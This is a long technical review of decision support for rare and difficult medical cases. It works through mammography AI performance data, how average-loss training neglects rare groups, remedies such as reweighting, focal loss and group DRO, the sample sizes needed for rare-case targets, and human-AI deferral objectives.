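# Designing decision support for rare and difficult cases

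## Rare cases, hard cases and the help experts need

Decision support systems are computer systems that give advice, predictions or warnings to a person making a decision. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), a textbook chapter, dates one of the earliest used in hospitals, a program that interprets lung-function tests, to 1977. Developers usually build and judge these systems by their average accuracy, or a similar score, over all cases. Each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so routine cases dominate the average. But experts mostly manage routine cases without help, and the textbook chapter recommends diagnostic assistance for complex or rare cases, or for inexperienced clinicians.

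*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes a healthy 23-year-old woman who took a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne and developed acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure in which blood oxygen drops dangerously low. Her blood cultures grew nothing, and tests for autoimmune disease gave no explanation. As she moved toward multi-organ failure, her doctors considered a lung transplant. After consulting infectious disease and rheumatology specialists, they suspected a very rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. Its developers had trained it largely on ARDS from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and it relied on rising inflammatory markers, positive cultures and a typical pattern of decline. Researchers use the term "brittleness" for this kind of failure in situations that a system's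 designers did not foresee.

The paper presents the case as real but cites no case report for it, and does not say what an alert would have changed. Her doctors could see that she was gravely ill but did not know the cause.

The reaction is rare. Ahmadi, McArthur and colleagues (2025), in *Trimethoprim-Sulfamethoxazole and Acute Respiratory Failure in Adolescents and Young Adults*, searched two decades of Ontario health records under the drug's generic name. Of 44,801 people aged 10 to 24 who started it, 15 (0.03%) had a hospital visit with acute respiratory failure within 30 days, compared with 0.01% of those who started amoxicillin, another antibiotic. That is roughly one extra case for every 4,000 to 5,000 young people treated. A doctor could easily prescribe the drug for years without seeing a case, and a model trained on a single hospital's records might have no example to learn from.

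### Rarity and difficulty

The woman's illness was rare, her doctors struggled to explain it, and the warning system failed on it. These facts often occur together, but none implies the others. A rare case is of a kind that seldom occurs in the population served, whether or not it is hard to judge. A hard case is one that the expert, the system or both often get wrong, so we always need to say for whom it is hard.

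Stroke is common but hard to diagnose. In *Burden of Harm from Diagnostic Error Still High*, David Newman-Toker, who led a large American study of misdiagnosis, says doctors miss 17.5% of strokes but about 1.5% of heart attacks, although the two are about equally common. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is another example. *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis*, a review, reports misdiagnosis rates between 8.3% and 25.3% for most of the patient groups it covers, but the rates range from under 1% to 86% overall because researchers define error so differently. A common illness can also take a rare form. The 2003 textbook chapter notes that most clinicians can read a straightforward heart tracing but may miss an unusual presentation of a heart attack.

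A case can be harder for an expert simply because it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that cancers stayed at about 1% of the workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. The likely reason is that people become less willing to call an ambiguous image suspicious when nearly everything they see is normal. But the two conditions also differed in that one was real work and the other was plainly an experiment. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which people did not miss rarer targets more often, possibly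 because the task was easy.

A trained model with a fixed threshold applies the same standard to every image, even after a long run of normal ones. Rarity affects the model during training, because it has few examples of rare cases to learn from.

### Measuring performance

Simple accuracy is a poor guide when disease is uncommon. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (Kwon, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared radiologists with an artificial intelligence (AI) program on the recorded mammograms of 89,855 Korean women, of whom 143 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. A program that called every mammogram normal would have been right 99.8% of the time but missed all 143 cancers.

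Medical studies therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. It was 69.9% for the Korean radiologists and 67.1% for the program, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag. The program's was much higher, at 93.0% against the radiologists' 77.6%. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

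These measures are still averages over every kind of cancer in the sample, so they depend heavily on which cancers it includes. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a study of another AI system in Norway, reports an AUC of 0.98 for screen-detected cancers alone. The AUC falls to 0.93 when the study also counts interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next appointment. The tenth of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the screen-detected cancers and 38% of the interval cancers. A buyer who saw only the 0.98 would know only how the system performs on cancers that radiologists already catch.

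One remedy is a case-specific performance target, a minimum level of performance that the system must meet on a named kind of case, however well it performs on average. The number of targets could be manageable. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2024), a summary of Newman-Toker's study, 15 diseases account for about half of all serious harm from misdiagnosis.

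A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A system can be well calibrated overall but overconfident on a rare kind of case, which is why Azhir and colleagues want developers to measure calibration on rare cases separately.

### Four combinations of difficulty

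A case can be easy or hard for the expert and, separately, easy or hard for the system. The 143 Korean cancers give only a rough idea of how often each combination occurs, because a single miss does not prove that a case is hard.

| | AI flagged the mammogram | AI did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist flagged it** | 79 cancers | 21 cancers |
| **Radiologist did not flag it** | 17 cancers | 26 cancers |

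The radiologists and the program missed 26 of the same cancers, compared with about 14 expected if they had missed cancers independently of each other. They tended to fail on the same cancers, which limits how much any combination of them can help.

The system's advice changes few decisions when it and the expert both do well, as on the 79 cancers that both flagged. The advice may still save time or catch a lapse of attention.

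Advice adds most where the expert is weak and the system is strong. Examples are the 17 cancers that only the program flagged and some interval cancers. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence*, ran an AI system on the earlier screening mammograms of 293 British interval cancers. It flagged 31.7% of them, and the first human reader had flagged 7.2%. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because interval cancers are by definition those that the screening programme did not detect, and some of the tumours may not yet have existed. Several authors also worked for the system's developer. Even so, the 93 flagged mammograms are a real opportunity if radiologists can tell them from the false alarms. In the Korean data, only 1.5% of the women whom the program flagged had cancer.

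Other cases are the opposite, easy for the expert and hard for the system. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location*, a Norwegian review of 270 cancers, reports 24 screen-detected cancers with AI scores of 7 or less on a ten-point scale. The reviewing radiologists judged five of those 24 to be visible enough to count as misses by the system. In such cases, a reader who treats a low score as an all-clear would do better without the system's advice.

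Some cases are hard for both radiologists and AI. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists who reviewed the original mammograms for 119 Swiss interval cancers found no sign of disease in 82. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers found after screening with a newer, three-dimensional form of mammography. In 41% of them, nothing was visible even on review. An AI model marked the correct site in 35% of the 46 and a wrong site in 24%.

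A firm recommendation is little use in such a case and may do harm. A system can help more by warning that the case lies outside what it handles well, suggesting a specialist or another test, or offering a wider list of possibilities. DXplain, a program from Massachusetts General Hospital, produces such a list from a patient's signs, symptoms and laboratory results. It ranks possible diagnoses from more than 2,000 diseases, gives its reasons and suggests further investigations. An early list that included drug reaction might have helped the woman with failing lungs more than an alarm.

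### Abstention, deferral and reliance

The right help depends on a case's combination of rarity and difficulty, which nobody knows for certain when deciding. Designers can act on a guess in several ways.

Abstention means the system gives no answer on a case, or does not endorse its first answer. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases alone. A system that answers 80 cases out of 100 and gets 76 of them right has a coverage of 80% and a selective accuracy of 95%. The 95% excludes the other 20 cases, which go to the expert and are probably not easy.

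A deferral rule sends some cases to the expert and leaves the rest to the system. A good rule accounts for the expert's weaknesses as well as the system's, because handing over a case helps little if the expert will also get it wrong.

When a person sees the system's advice and then decides, the question is one of reliance, meaning whether the person follows the advice. Conditional reliance means following it only when it is likely to be right. Designers hope for complementarity, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) separates the two ideas by noting that a pair who exchange information can reach an answer that neither started with.

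The Korean radiologists had slightly higher sensitivity than the program, so complementarity in finding cancers would mean catching more than the 100 of 143 that they found alone. Recalling every woman whom either the radiologist or the program flagged would have caught 117, but it would also have added the program's false alarms to a recall rate that was already 22.5%. To catch the extra cancers without the extra false alarms, someone has to judge which is right when the radiologist and the program disagree.

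That is easier where the errors follow a pattern. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine, in which people and an AI system checked conversations for threats. People caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a chatbot trying to get a researcher's email address, but they missed technical threats that the AI caught, such as disguised links. Cases where people could correct the AI were fairly few overall, so the difficulty was finding them.

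### Routine cases and the need for data

*What does it mean to provide decision support* (Richard, Mayag and colleagues, 2020) disputes the assumption, made in this report so far, that help means advice. Its objection applies to what it calls customary cases, the everyday consultations of a competent specialist. Such a doctor already knows the guidelines. A recommendation repeats them, takes time to check, and makes it less clear who is responsible if it is wrong. The paper cites studies in which physicians overrode between 54% and 91% of recommendations.

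Their alternative is based on observations of endocrinology consultations in Lyon's public hospitals and more than 12,000 logged events from the hospital software. The model they built from this material suggests that doctors spend more time searching for facts about the patient than analysing them. The researchers therefore propose a system that learns from past searches which data doctors will want, presents those data at the start of the consultation, and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. The evidence comes from one specialty in one group of hospitals, and it shows what doctors looked for but doesn't establish that faster retrieval improves diagnosis.

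Richard and colleagues accept that recommendations can suit complex cases. Their argument depends on the doctor's competence, which an uncommon case puts in doubt. The doctor still needs data, however. In the antibiotic case, the decisive fact was a prescription for acne. A tool that learns from past searches might well rank such a prescription low for a patient with failing lungs, because few earlier searches would have needed it. So retrieval can favour common cases much as prediction does.

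A system that offers data on routine cases and advice on unusual ones also needs some signal for when to switch between them. The two can be hard to tell apart because a rare illness often looks like a common one at first.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Azhir and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds, from stated assumptions, that training for the average neglects rare cases. Their paper contains no data of its own, so it can't be used to estimate how large the loss is in any particular hospital.

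Researchers can test a system on the recorded cases of tens of thousands of patients whose outcomes are known, and for rare kinds of case there is often no other way to collect enough examples. But the Korean and British radiologists made their decisions without seeing the program's output. Its advice could have helped with the 17 cancers that only the program flagged, though we don't know how many of those flags a radiologist would have acted on.

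Experiments can answer this question, because the researcher controls who sees which advice. In medicine they are usually reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same set of images or slides with and without assistance. These studies are often small. Among the seven clinical experiments in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026), one had 7 orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays, and another gave 21 medical professionals advice from a simulated AI on 20 heart tracings. A dozen images can include few rare kinds of case. Reader studies can also be unrealistic. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss fewer cancers in a session full of cancers, so a laboratory study may understate how much help they need at work. Experiments are scarce too, and a 2019 review that Richard and colleagues cite found clinical trials for only three of 60 machine-learning systems for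 infectious diseases.

Studies of systems in use include real patients, real time pressure and the ways people work around a tool, but they cannot easily show cause. The Ontario antibiotic study had this problem. Ahmadi and colleagues balanced their groups on 84 characteristics but still could not rule out that the infections, rather than the antibiotic, had caused some of the lung failure. Because there were so few events, their estimate of the increase in risk ranged from almost nothing to nearly eightfold. Anyone measuring a decision-support system's effect on an equally rare harm will face the same difficulties.

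## What training for average accuracy does to rare cases, in theory

The early-warning system that missed the young woman's drug reaction had learned mostly from patients with more common causes of lung failure. Azhir and colleagues argue that errors like this follow from the mathematics of training. Part of their argument is right, but their central inequality is wrong, and correcting it affects which remedies can work.

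### How a group enters the average

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal settings, written θ, until its errors on past cases are small. A loss function L scores each prediction, with zero for a perfect one and higher numbers for worse ones. If x stands for what is known about a patient, f(x) for the model's prediction and y for what actually happened, training looks for the settings with the lowest expected loss:

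θ* = arg min E[L(y, f(x))]

The expectation E is an average over the population. In practice, developers minimise the average over their training records. This procedure is known as empirical risk minimisation and is called ordinary training below.

Suppose there are n patients and a share p of them have a rare kind of case. Write R for the average loss on the rare cases and C for the average loss on the common ones. The rare cases contribute pn × R to the total and the common cases contribute (1 − p)n × C. Dividing by n gives

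average loss = (1 − p) × C + p × R

Training that minimizes average loss weights each group of patients by its share of the data. Suppose 1 patient in 10,000 has a rare kind of case, and the model's average loss is 5 on those patients and 0.1 on everyone else. Predicting every rare case perfectly would lower the overall average by 0.0005. Cutting the loss on everyone else from 0.1 to 0.0995 would lower it by almost the same amount.

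The weights also depend on how hospitals collected the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the tests they had, and notes that each group's share reflects what doctors happened to order at the time and may change as practice changes.

### The gradient argument

Training changes θ in small steps. The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as θ changes, and each step goes the opposite way. The gradient of the average loss is (1 − p)∇C + p∇R. Azhir and colleagues claim that prevalence necessarily suppresses the rare group's part:

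‖∇R‖ ≤ p/(1 − p) × ‖∇C‖

The double bars denote length. If p is 1%, the rare gradient could be at most one ninety-ninth as long as the common one. They conclude that as p approaches zero, the trained model approaches the one that common cases alone would produce.

The inequality fails at exactly the point that training aims for. At a minimum of the average loss the overall gradient is zero, so (1 − p)∇C + p∇R = 0, and therefore

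∇R = −((1 − p)/p) × ∇C

At a minimum of the average loss, the two groups' prevalence-weighted gradients are equal and opposite. The rare group's own average gradient is therefore 99 times as long as the common group's when the rare group's prevalence, p, is 1%, unless both gradients are zero. The lengths of the weighted gradients are in the ratio p/(1 − p) when the groups' own gradients are equally long, which may be roughly true early in training.

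A toy model with a single setting, θ, supports part of the argument. Let the common loss be θ² and the rare loss (θ − 1)², so θ = 0 is best for common cases and θ = 1 is best for rare ones. If p is the share of cases that are rare, the average loss is lowest at θ = p. With p at 1%, the common loss there is 0.0001 and the rare loss is 0.98. The model neglects the rare group almost completely, as Azhir and colleagues say, even though the gradient of the rare loss there is 99 times as long as that of the common loss.

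If the model has two settings, one that affects only common cases and one that affects only rare cases, training can set the first to 0 and the second to 1. Both losses are then zero for any p above zero, so weighting by frequency does no harm unless some further condition causes the model to neglect rare cases.

### When the rare group loses out

One such condition is limited capacity, where the model can't fit both groups well, or can't fit both as closely as it could fit either alone. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) prove an extreme case for linear models, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. In their example, each class contains a common and a rare subclass. As the rare subclasses' share of the data shrinks towards zero, so does an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on its worst subclass. A model trained to do well on its worst subclass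 instead finds a boundary that works for every subclass.

Developers often limit a model's capacity by penalising large parameter values, so that it does not memorise its training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. With a strong penalty, a model trained in the ordinary way classified 97.6% of the training photographs correctly, but only 35.7% of those with the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

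A model can neglect rare cases because it has too few examples of them, even when it has ample capacity. With the usual weak penalty, the same network classified every training photograph correctly. Its loss was close to zero on all groups, so the weight given to each group hardly mattered. On new photographs it was right 97.3% of the time overall and 60.0% of the time in the worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, few enough for a large network to memorise without learning what they have in common.

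The bird images also show how features can conflict. Most waterbirds in the set appear on water, so a model that relies on the background is usually right, but it misclassifies a waterbird in a field. In the antibiotic case, blood cultures were probably misleading in the same way. Positive cultures point to the common causes of lung failure, and their absence was reassuring when it should not have been.

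Training can also stop before a model has learned the rare classes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified problem in which every class has its own setting. After t steps of size α, a class of frequency p retains a share (1 − αp)ᵗ of its initial error. With α = 1, a class that makes up half the data has 0.1% of its error left after ten steps, while a class with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 still has about 90% left after a thousand. Larger steps don't solve the problem because they make learning unstable on the most common class.

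They found the same delay in a real network. Half of their images came from ten classes with about 5,000 images each, and half from about 10,000 classes with five each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. Adam, a widely used training method whose steps depend less on the size of the gradient, made progress on both. They also constructed imbalanced data that gradient descent fits quickly, so imbalance alone is not enough to cause the delay here either. Their results concern only fitting the training data, and the bird photographs show that a good fit does not guarantee accuracy on new cases.

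Finally, some rare cases look like something else. Sohoni and colleagues define inherent hardness as the lowest error that any model could achieve on its worst subclass. Changing the weights cannot reduce it, but a new test or a better scan might.

### Reweighting, costs and focal loss

The obvious remedy is to multiply each group's loss by one divided by the group's share of the data, so that every group counts equally. If a rare group makes up 1 in 10,000 records, each of its records then counts as much as 9,999 common ones, including any that are mislabelled.

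Reweighting can also distort a model's probabilities. If developers multiply the loss on patients who have a disease by w, the best-fitting model's predicted odds of disease are w times the true odds. When w is 100, a patient whose true risk is 0.1% gets a predicted risk of about 9%. Developers can divide the predicted odds by w afterwards, but they have to remember to do it, and the correction is exact only for a model that fits well.

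Cost-sensitive learning sets the weights by the harm of each error instead of by frequency. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every patient whose risk is above 1%. Azhir and colleagues object that estimates of these harms are often unavailable or disputed, and that fixed estimates are too rigid for changing circumstances. The first objection applies equally to their proposal, which adds up weights for mortality risk, discovery value and equity.

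Focal loss needs no list of groups. If q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, the loss is

focal loss = −a × (1 − q)ᵞ × log q

Here a is an optional class weight, and γ controls how strongly the formula discounts cases the model already gets right. With γ = 2, a case with q = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss and a case with q = 0.1 keeps 81%. Suppose one rare case has q = 0.1 and 9,999 common cases have q = 0.9. The common cases together contribute about 460 times as much as the rare one under the ordinary logarithmic loss, and still between five and six times as much under focal loss. This fits Azhir and colleagues' view that focal loss helps with moderate imbalance but not when prevalence is far below 1%. Focal loss also raises the relative weight of hard cases whether or not they are rare, so a common case with a wrong label gets the same increase.

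Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tested several such losses on chest X-rays with 15 labels, five of them rare. With ordinary training, the model missed 66.5% of the rare findings. An asymmetric loss reduced this to 55.1%, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 0.012 to 0.103. When they added weights for rare classes, the miss rate rose to 61.4% and the gap widened to 0.137. The test set had only 56 rare findings, so the differences in miss rate are very uncertain.

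### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average with a maximum:

minimise over θ the larger of C and R

With more than two groups, it minimises the largest of their losses. In Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, each group's weight grows while its loss is high, and the model learns from the weighted examples. In the one-setting example above, minimising the largest loss gives θ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 for both groups. The rare group's loss falls from 0.98 to 0.25, but the average loss rises about 25-fold, from 0.0099 to 0.25. This is an extreme case, but it shows why Azhir and colleagues consider the method too conservative for many clinical uses.

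The measured drops in accuracy were much smaller. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, reweighting by inverse share and group DRO on three tasks: classifying the birds, identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MultiNLI). They tuned each method separately. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, both on new cases.

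| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| **CelebA** | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| **MultiNLI** | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Group DRO worked well only when the researchers also stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Without that, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. Because small groups do worse on new data than on training data, the researchers also added C/√n to the loss of each group of n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. With a strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

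Later work reports more drawbacks. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected more errors than retraining only a network's last layer, but took longer. On one artificial dataset, the network initially got nearly all the minority cases wrong, and group DRO fixed about half of the minority cases. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard DRO lowered the average group loss but also lowered two measures of output quality, by 2.1 and 1.4 points.

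*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that, on small datasets, the group weights can collapse onto a single hard group. One group in that study, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans. The study uses a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality, which prevents the collapse but doesn't fix the shortage of scans.

The least encouraging results come from hospital records. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions for 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals and about 52,000 intensive-care patients from two other databases. They compared ordinary training on all the data with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, model selection by worst-group results and several forms of distributionally robust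 optimization (DRO). With few exceptions, no alternative did better for each group than ordinary training. They suggest collecting more data on the groups for which models predict poorly, or adding measurements that make the outcome easier to predict.

Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and most of the groups were large. The smallest racial group in the Stanford data had 8,189 patients. They acknowledge that the methods might help where the imbalance is extreme, so their study doesn't settle the question for rare diseases. But it suggests that the gains on images of birds and celebrities, where researchers knew in advance which misleading feature to correct for, won't automatically carry over.

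The study also found that the "worst" group is hard to define. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted the average rate for each age group would have a loss more than four times as high for the older group, only because their outcomes are less certain. Worst-group training would then concentrate on older patients, whether or not the model could predict their outcomes any better.

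All these methods except focal loss require a group label for each training case. Sohoni and colleagues tried to guess the groups by training an ordinary model and clustering the cases by how the model represented them. They then applied group DRO to the clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on the birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on the celebrities, though the latter was far short of the 89.3% they reached with the true group labels. There was essentially no gain on a set of skin-lesion images.

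### Weighting rare cases while protecting common ones

Azhir and colleagues propose a compromise. In the notation used here, it is

minimise C + λR, subject to common-case performance ≥ a baseline

The number λ sets the weight of the rare loss. Ordinary training corresponds to λ = p/(1 − p), and λ = 1 gives the two groups equal weight. The baseline is meant to prevent what the paper calls a "reverse" fallacy, in which a system serves rare cases in a way that unacceptably harms common ones.

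In the one-setting example, if the common loss may not exceed 0.01, then θ cannot exceed 0.1 and the rare loss cannot fall below 0.81. Any λ above about 0.11 gives the same model, so when the two groups conflict this sharply, the baseline determines the result and λ hardly matters. The formula also sets no upper limit on the loss for rare patients, because its only constraint is on the loss for common ones.

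The paper says that choosing λ is a political question as well as a technical one. It proposes that clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists agree on λ through a structured process like the one that produces clinical guidelines, with written reasons and regular review. Hospitals could choose different values. A referral centre for rare heart disease might give more weight to unusual forms of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, than a community hospital would. Anyone who wants λ close to zero would have to justify it. The procedure is sensible, but it should also cover the baseline.

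### Targets, gaps and calibration

A performance target set specifically for rare cases, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%, guarantees those patients a minimum level of performance that the constrained objective does not. A developer can build the target into training or check it afterwards.

Azhir and colleagues define the Rare Case Performance Gap as performance on common cases minus performance on rare ones. Their research group's website gives the example of a system that is 95% accurate on typical cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, a gap of 35 points. If accuracy on typical cases alone fell to 70%, the gap would shrink to 10 points without helping patients with rare cases. If the two figures instead rose to 99% and 62%, both groups would be better off, but the gap would grow to 37 points. A minimum of 80% for each group would reject all three systems. Pfohl and colleagues describe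 a similar problem with training methods that force groups towards equal performance, which often fail to improve the model for any group and can make it worse for all of them.

The gap is still a useful warning that an average doesn't show how much accuracy varies. But a buyer choosing between systems needs both of the numbers used to calculate it.

A minimum sensitivity target needs a limit on false alarms, because a system can reach any sensitivity by flagging everyone. Pham and colleagues changed only a trained model's thresholds for rare findings, aiming for the highest sensitivity in the worst-off patient group while requiring at least 5% of flags to be correct on the tuning data. The share of rare findings missed fell from 47.1% to 26.9%, but flags for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. On a second, much larger dataset, misses fell only from 86.6% to 74.1%, and a sensitivity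 target of 90% would have been far out of reach at any tolerable rate of false alarms.

Azhir and colleagues also propose a Rare-Case Calibration Error:

RCCE = E[ |P(correct | rare, confidence) − confidence| ]

Calibration error on rare cases is the average gap between the system's stated confidence on those cases and the share of its answers that are correct. If the system is right on 60% of the rare cases where it claims 90% confidence, the error for those cases is 0.30. When rare cases are 1% of the total, an error of that size across them adds only 0.003 to the overall calibration error.

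Calibration error on rare cases is hard to estimate when there are few of them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system makes predictions on two rare cases, each with 80% confidence. It can be right on none, one or both, so the observed share correct is 0%, 50% or 100%, never 80%. The expected measured error is about 0.26, although the true error is zero. Reports of this error should therefore include the number of rare cases.

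### Dividing by prevalence

To decide which rare cases deserve separate monitoring, Azhir and colleagues suggest a Rarity Index:

Rarity Index = (1 / prevalence) × Clinical Utility Score

The score should reflect mortality, how quickly treatment has to start and what doctors might learn from the case. An index above 100 would call for explicit monitoring. The score has no stated scale, so this threshold has no fixed meaning. If scores run from 0 to 1, no condition with a prevalence above 1% can exceed the threshold, while a condition that affects 1 person in a million exceeds it with any score above 0.0001.

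Dividing by prevalence also reverses the usual public-health calculation, which multiplies harm per patient by the number of patients. Suppose one condition affects 1 person in 100 and has a score of 10, and another affects 1 in a million and has a score of 0.1. The index is 1,000 for the first and 100,000 for the second. In a population of a million, however, the first condition affects 10,000 people, each with more at stake than the one person who has the second. On their website, the authors defend the index by saying that a condition that severely harms 0.1% of patients should outrank a benign one that affects 1%. Multiplying harm by prevalence would also rank the severe condition higher if it were more than ten times as harmful per patient.

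The division is easier to justify if the index is used as a training weight. A group that makes up a share p of the data enters the loss with weight p, so multiplying its loss by score/p gives it a total influence equal to its score. Every condition would then count according to its importance, however many people have it. Some people will find that fair, and others will object that it treats diseases, rather than patients, as equals. But the authors present the index as a way to choose what to monitor, and for that purpose it favours the conditions about which monitoring can show the least.

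### How many rare cases a target needs

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a system's sensitivity for a rare condition is at least 90%. If the true sensitivity were 90%, the system would detect all of n cases with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 cases and 4.7% for 29. So the system must detect at least 29 cases without a miss to support the claim at 95% confidence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, collecting 29 cases takes about 290,000 patients.

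Testing 29 cases is enough only if the system detects all of them. If it misses one, the test needs 46 cases in total, or about 460,000 patients. A system with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of detecting all 29, so a hospital that tested just 29 cases would usually fail a system that should pass.

Existing datasets are mostly too small to measure performance on rare cases. The 89,855 Korean mammograms would include about nine cases of a condition with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The Ontario antibiotic study found only 15 cases of respiratory failure after the drug. In the smaller of the datasets that Pham and colleagues used, each rare finding had 3 to 19 test examples. A perfect score supports a sensitivity of at least 85% with 19 examples, but only at least 37% with 3.

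Hospitals can pool their records, or test a system on rare cases that specialist centres have collected over many years. A collected set avoids the need to screen hundreds of thousands of patients. But it contains only cases that someone eventually recognised, which may be the easier ones, and it cannot be used to measure false alarms in ordinary patients. For the rarest conditions, even a worldwide collection may be too small to check whether a system meets its target.

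### Learning from failures that recur

One response is to group cases by how systems fail on them instead of by disease. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) proposes this for segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or lesion on a scan. A hospital may only ever see a particular rare presentation once or twice, which is too few examples for a system to learn the correct outline. Pooling different rare presentations doesn't help, because they may look nothing alike.

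However, there are fewer types of error than diseases, and the same types recur. An outline spills into a bright neighbouring structure, a thin structure breaks into pieces, a small lesion near a sharp edge is missed, or the outline follows an artefact. Zhu therefore wants systems to learn which way a clinician usually corrects each type of error in a given context. Every case with that error would contribute, whatever the diagnosis. If ten rare diseases each appeared three times and all caused the same kind of spill, the system would have 30 examples of the spill instead of three of each disease.

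A shared memory of corrections could also spread mistakes and personal habits. Under Zhu's rule, the system would add a correction to the shared memory only after several clinicians had independently made it in similar cases. A correction that only one clinician makes repeatedly would affect only that clinician's results, and the system would discard a correction made only once. Where clinicians consistently disagree, the system would send similar cases for review. Zhu admits that the rule would slow learning in small hospitals and delay the use of knowledge that only one specialist has, which could be a serious loss, particularly for rare diseases.

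The proposal is a research agenda without supporting data. Zhu lists findings that would refute it, including that corrections help only on cases that look alike, or that the benefit disappears once several clinicians have to agree. The proposal is also limited to outlining. An outline that spills across a boundary is visible on the scan, and a clinician can fix it with a few strokes, but when a system leaves out the possibility of a drug reaction, there is nothing on the screen to correct.

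## Systems trained around the expert's errors, in theory and simulation

The training methods above do not account for the expert who will also look at the case. With an expert involved, the most accurate system is not necessarily the most useful one.

In an invented example of 1,000 cases, 950 are routine and 50 are hard for the expert. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| | Routine cases (950) | Hard cases (50) | Overall |
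|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert alone** | 931 | 30 | 96.1% |
| **System A alone** | 931 | 25 | 95.6% |
| **System B alone** | 893 | 40 | 93.3% |
| **Expert on routine cases, A on hard ones** | 931 | 25 | 95.6% |
| **Expert on routine cases, B on hard ones** | 931 | 40 | 97.1% |

System A is more accurate than system B. But an expert who follows A on hard cases does worse than they would alone, while one who follows B does better.

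The example assumes someone can tell which cases are hard. Suppose instead that a warning flag marks a share s of the hard cases and, by mistake, a share f of the routine ones, and that the expert follows B whenever the flag appears. Compared with working alone, the expert gains 10s correct answers on hard cases and loses 38f on routine ones. If the flag marks every hard case, it can also mark up to 26% of the routine cases before the benefit disappears. If it marks only half of the hard cases, the limit is 13%.

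### The team's loss

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, put the idea in general form. Written as a loss, and with the person's answer final whenever the person is asked, their objective is

team loss = E[ q(x) × (person's loss + c) + (1 − q(x)) × system's loss ]

The deferral rule q(x) equals 1 if case x goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the system. The number c is the penalty for asking the person, in the same units as the loss. For a given system, the best rule sends a case to the person whenever the person's expected loss plus c is lower than the system's expected loss.

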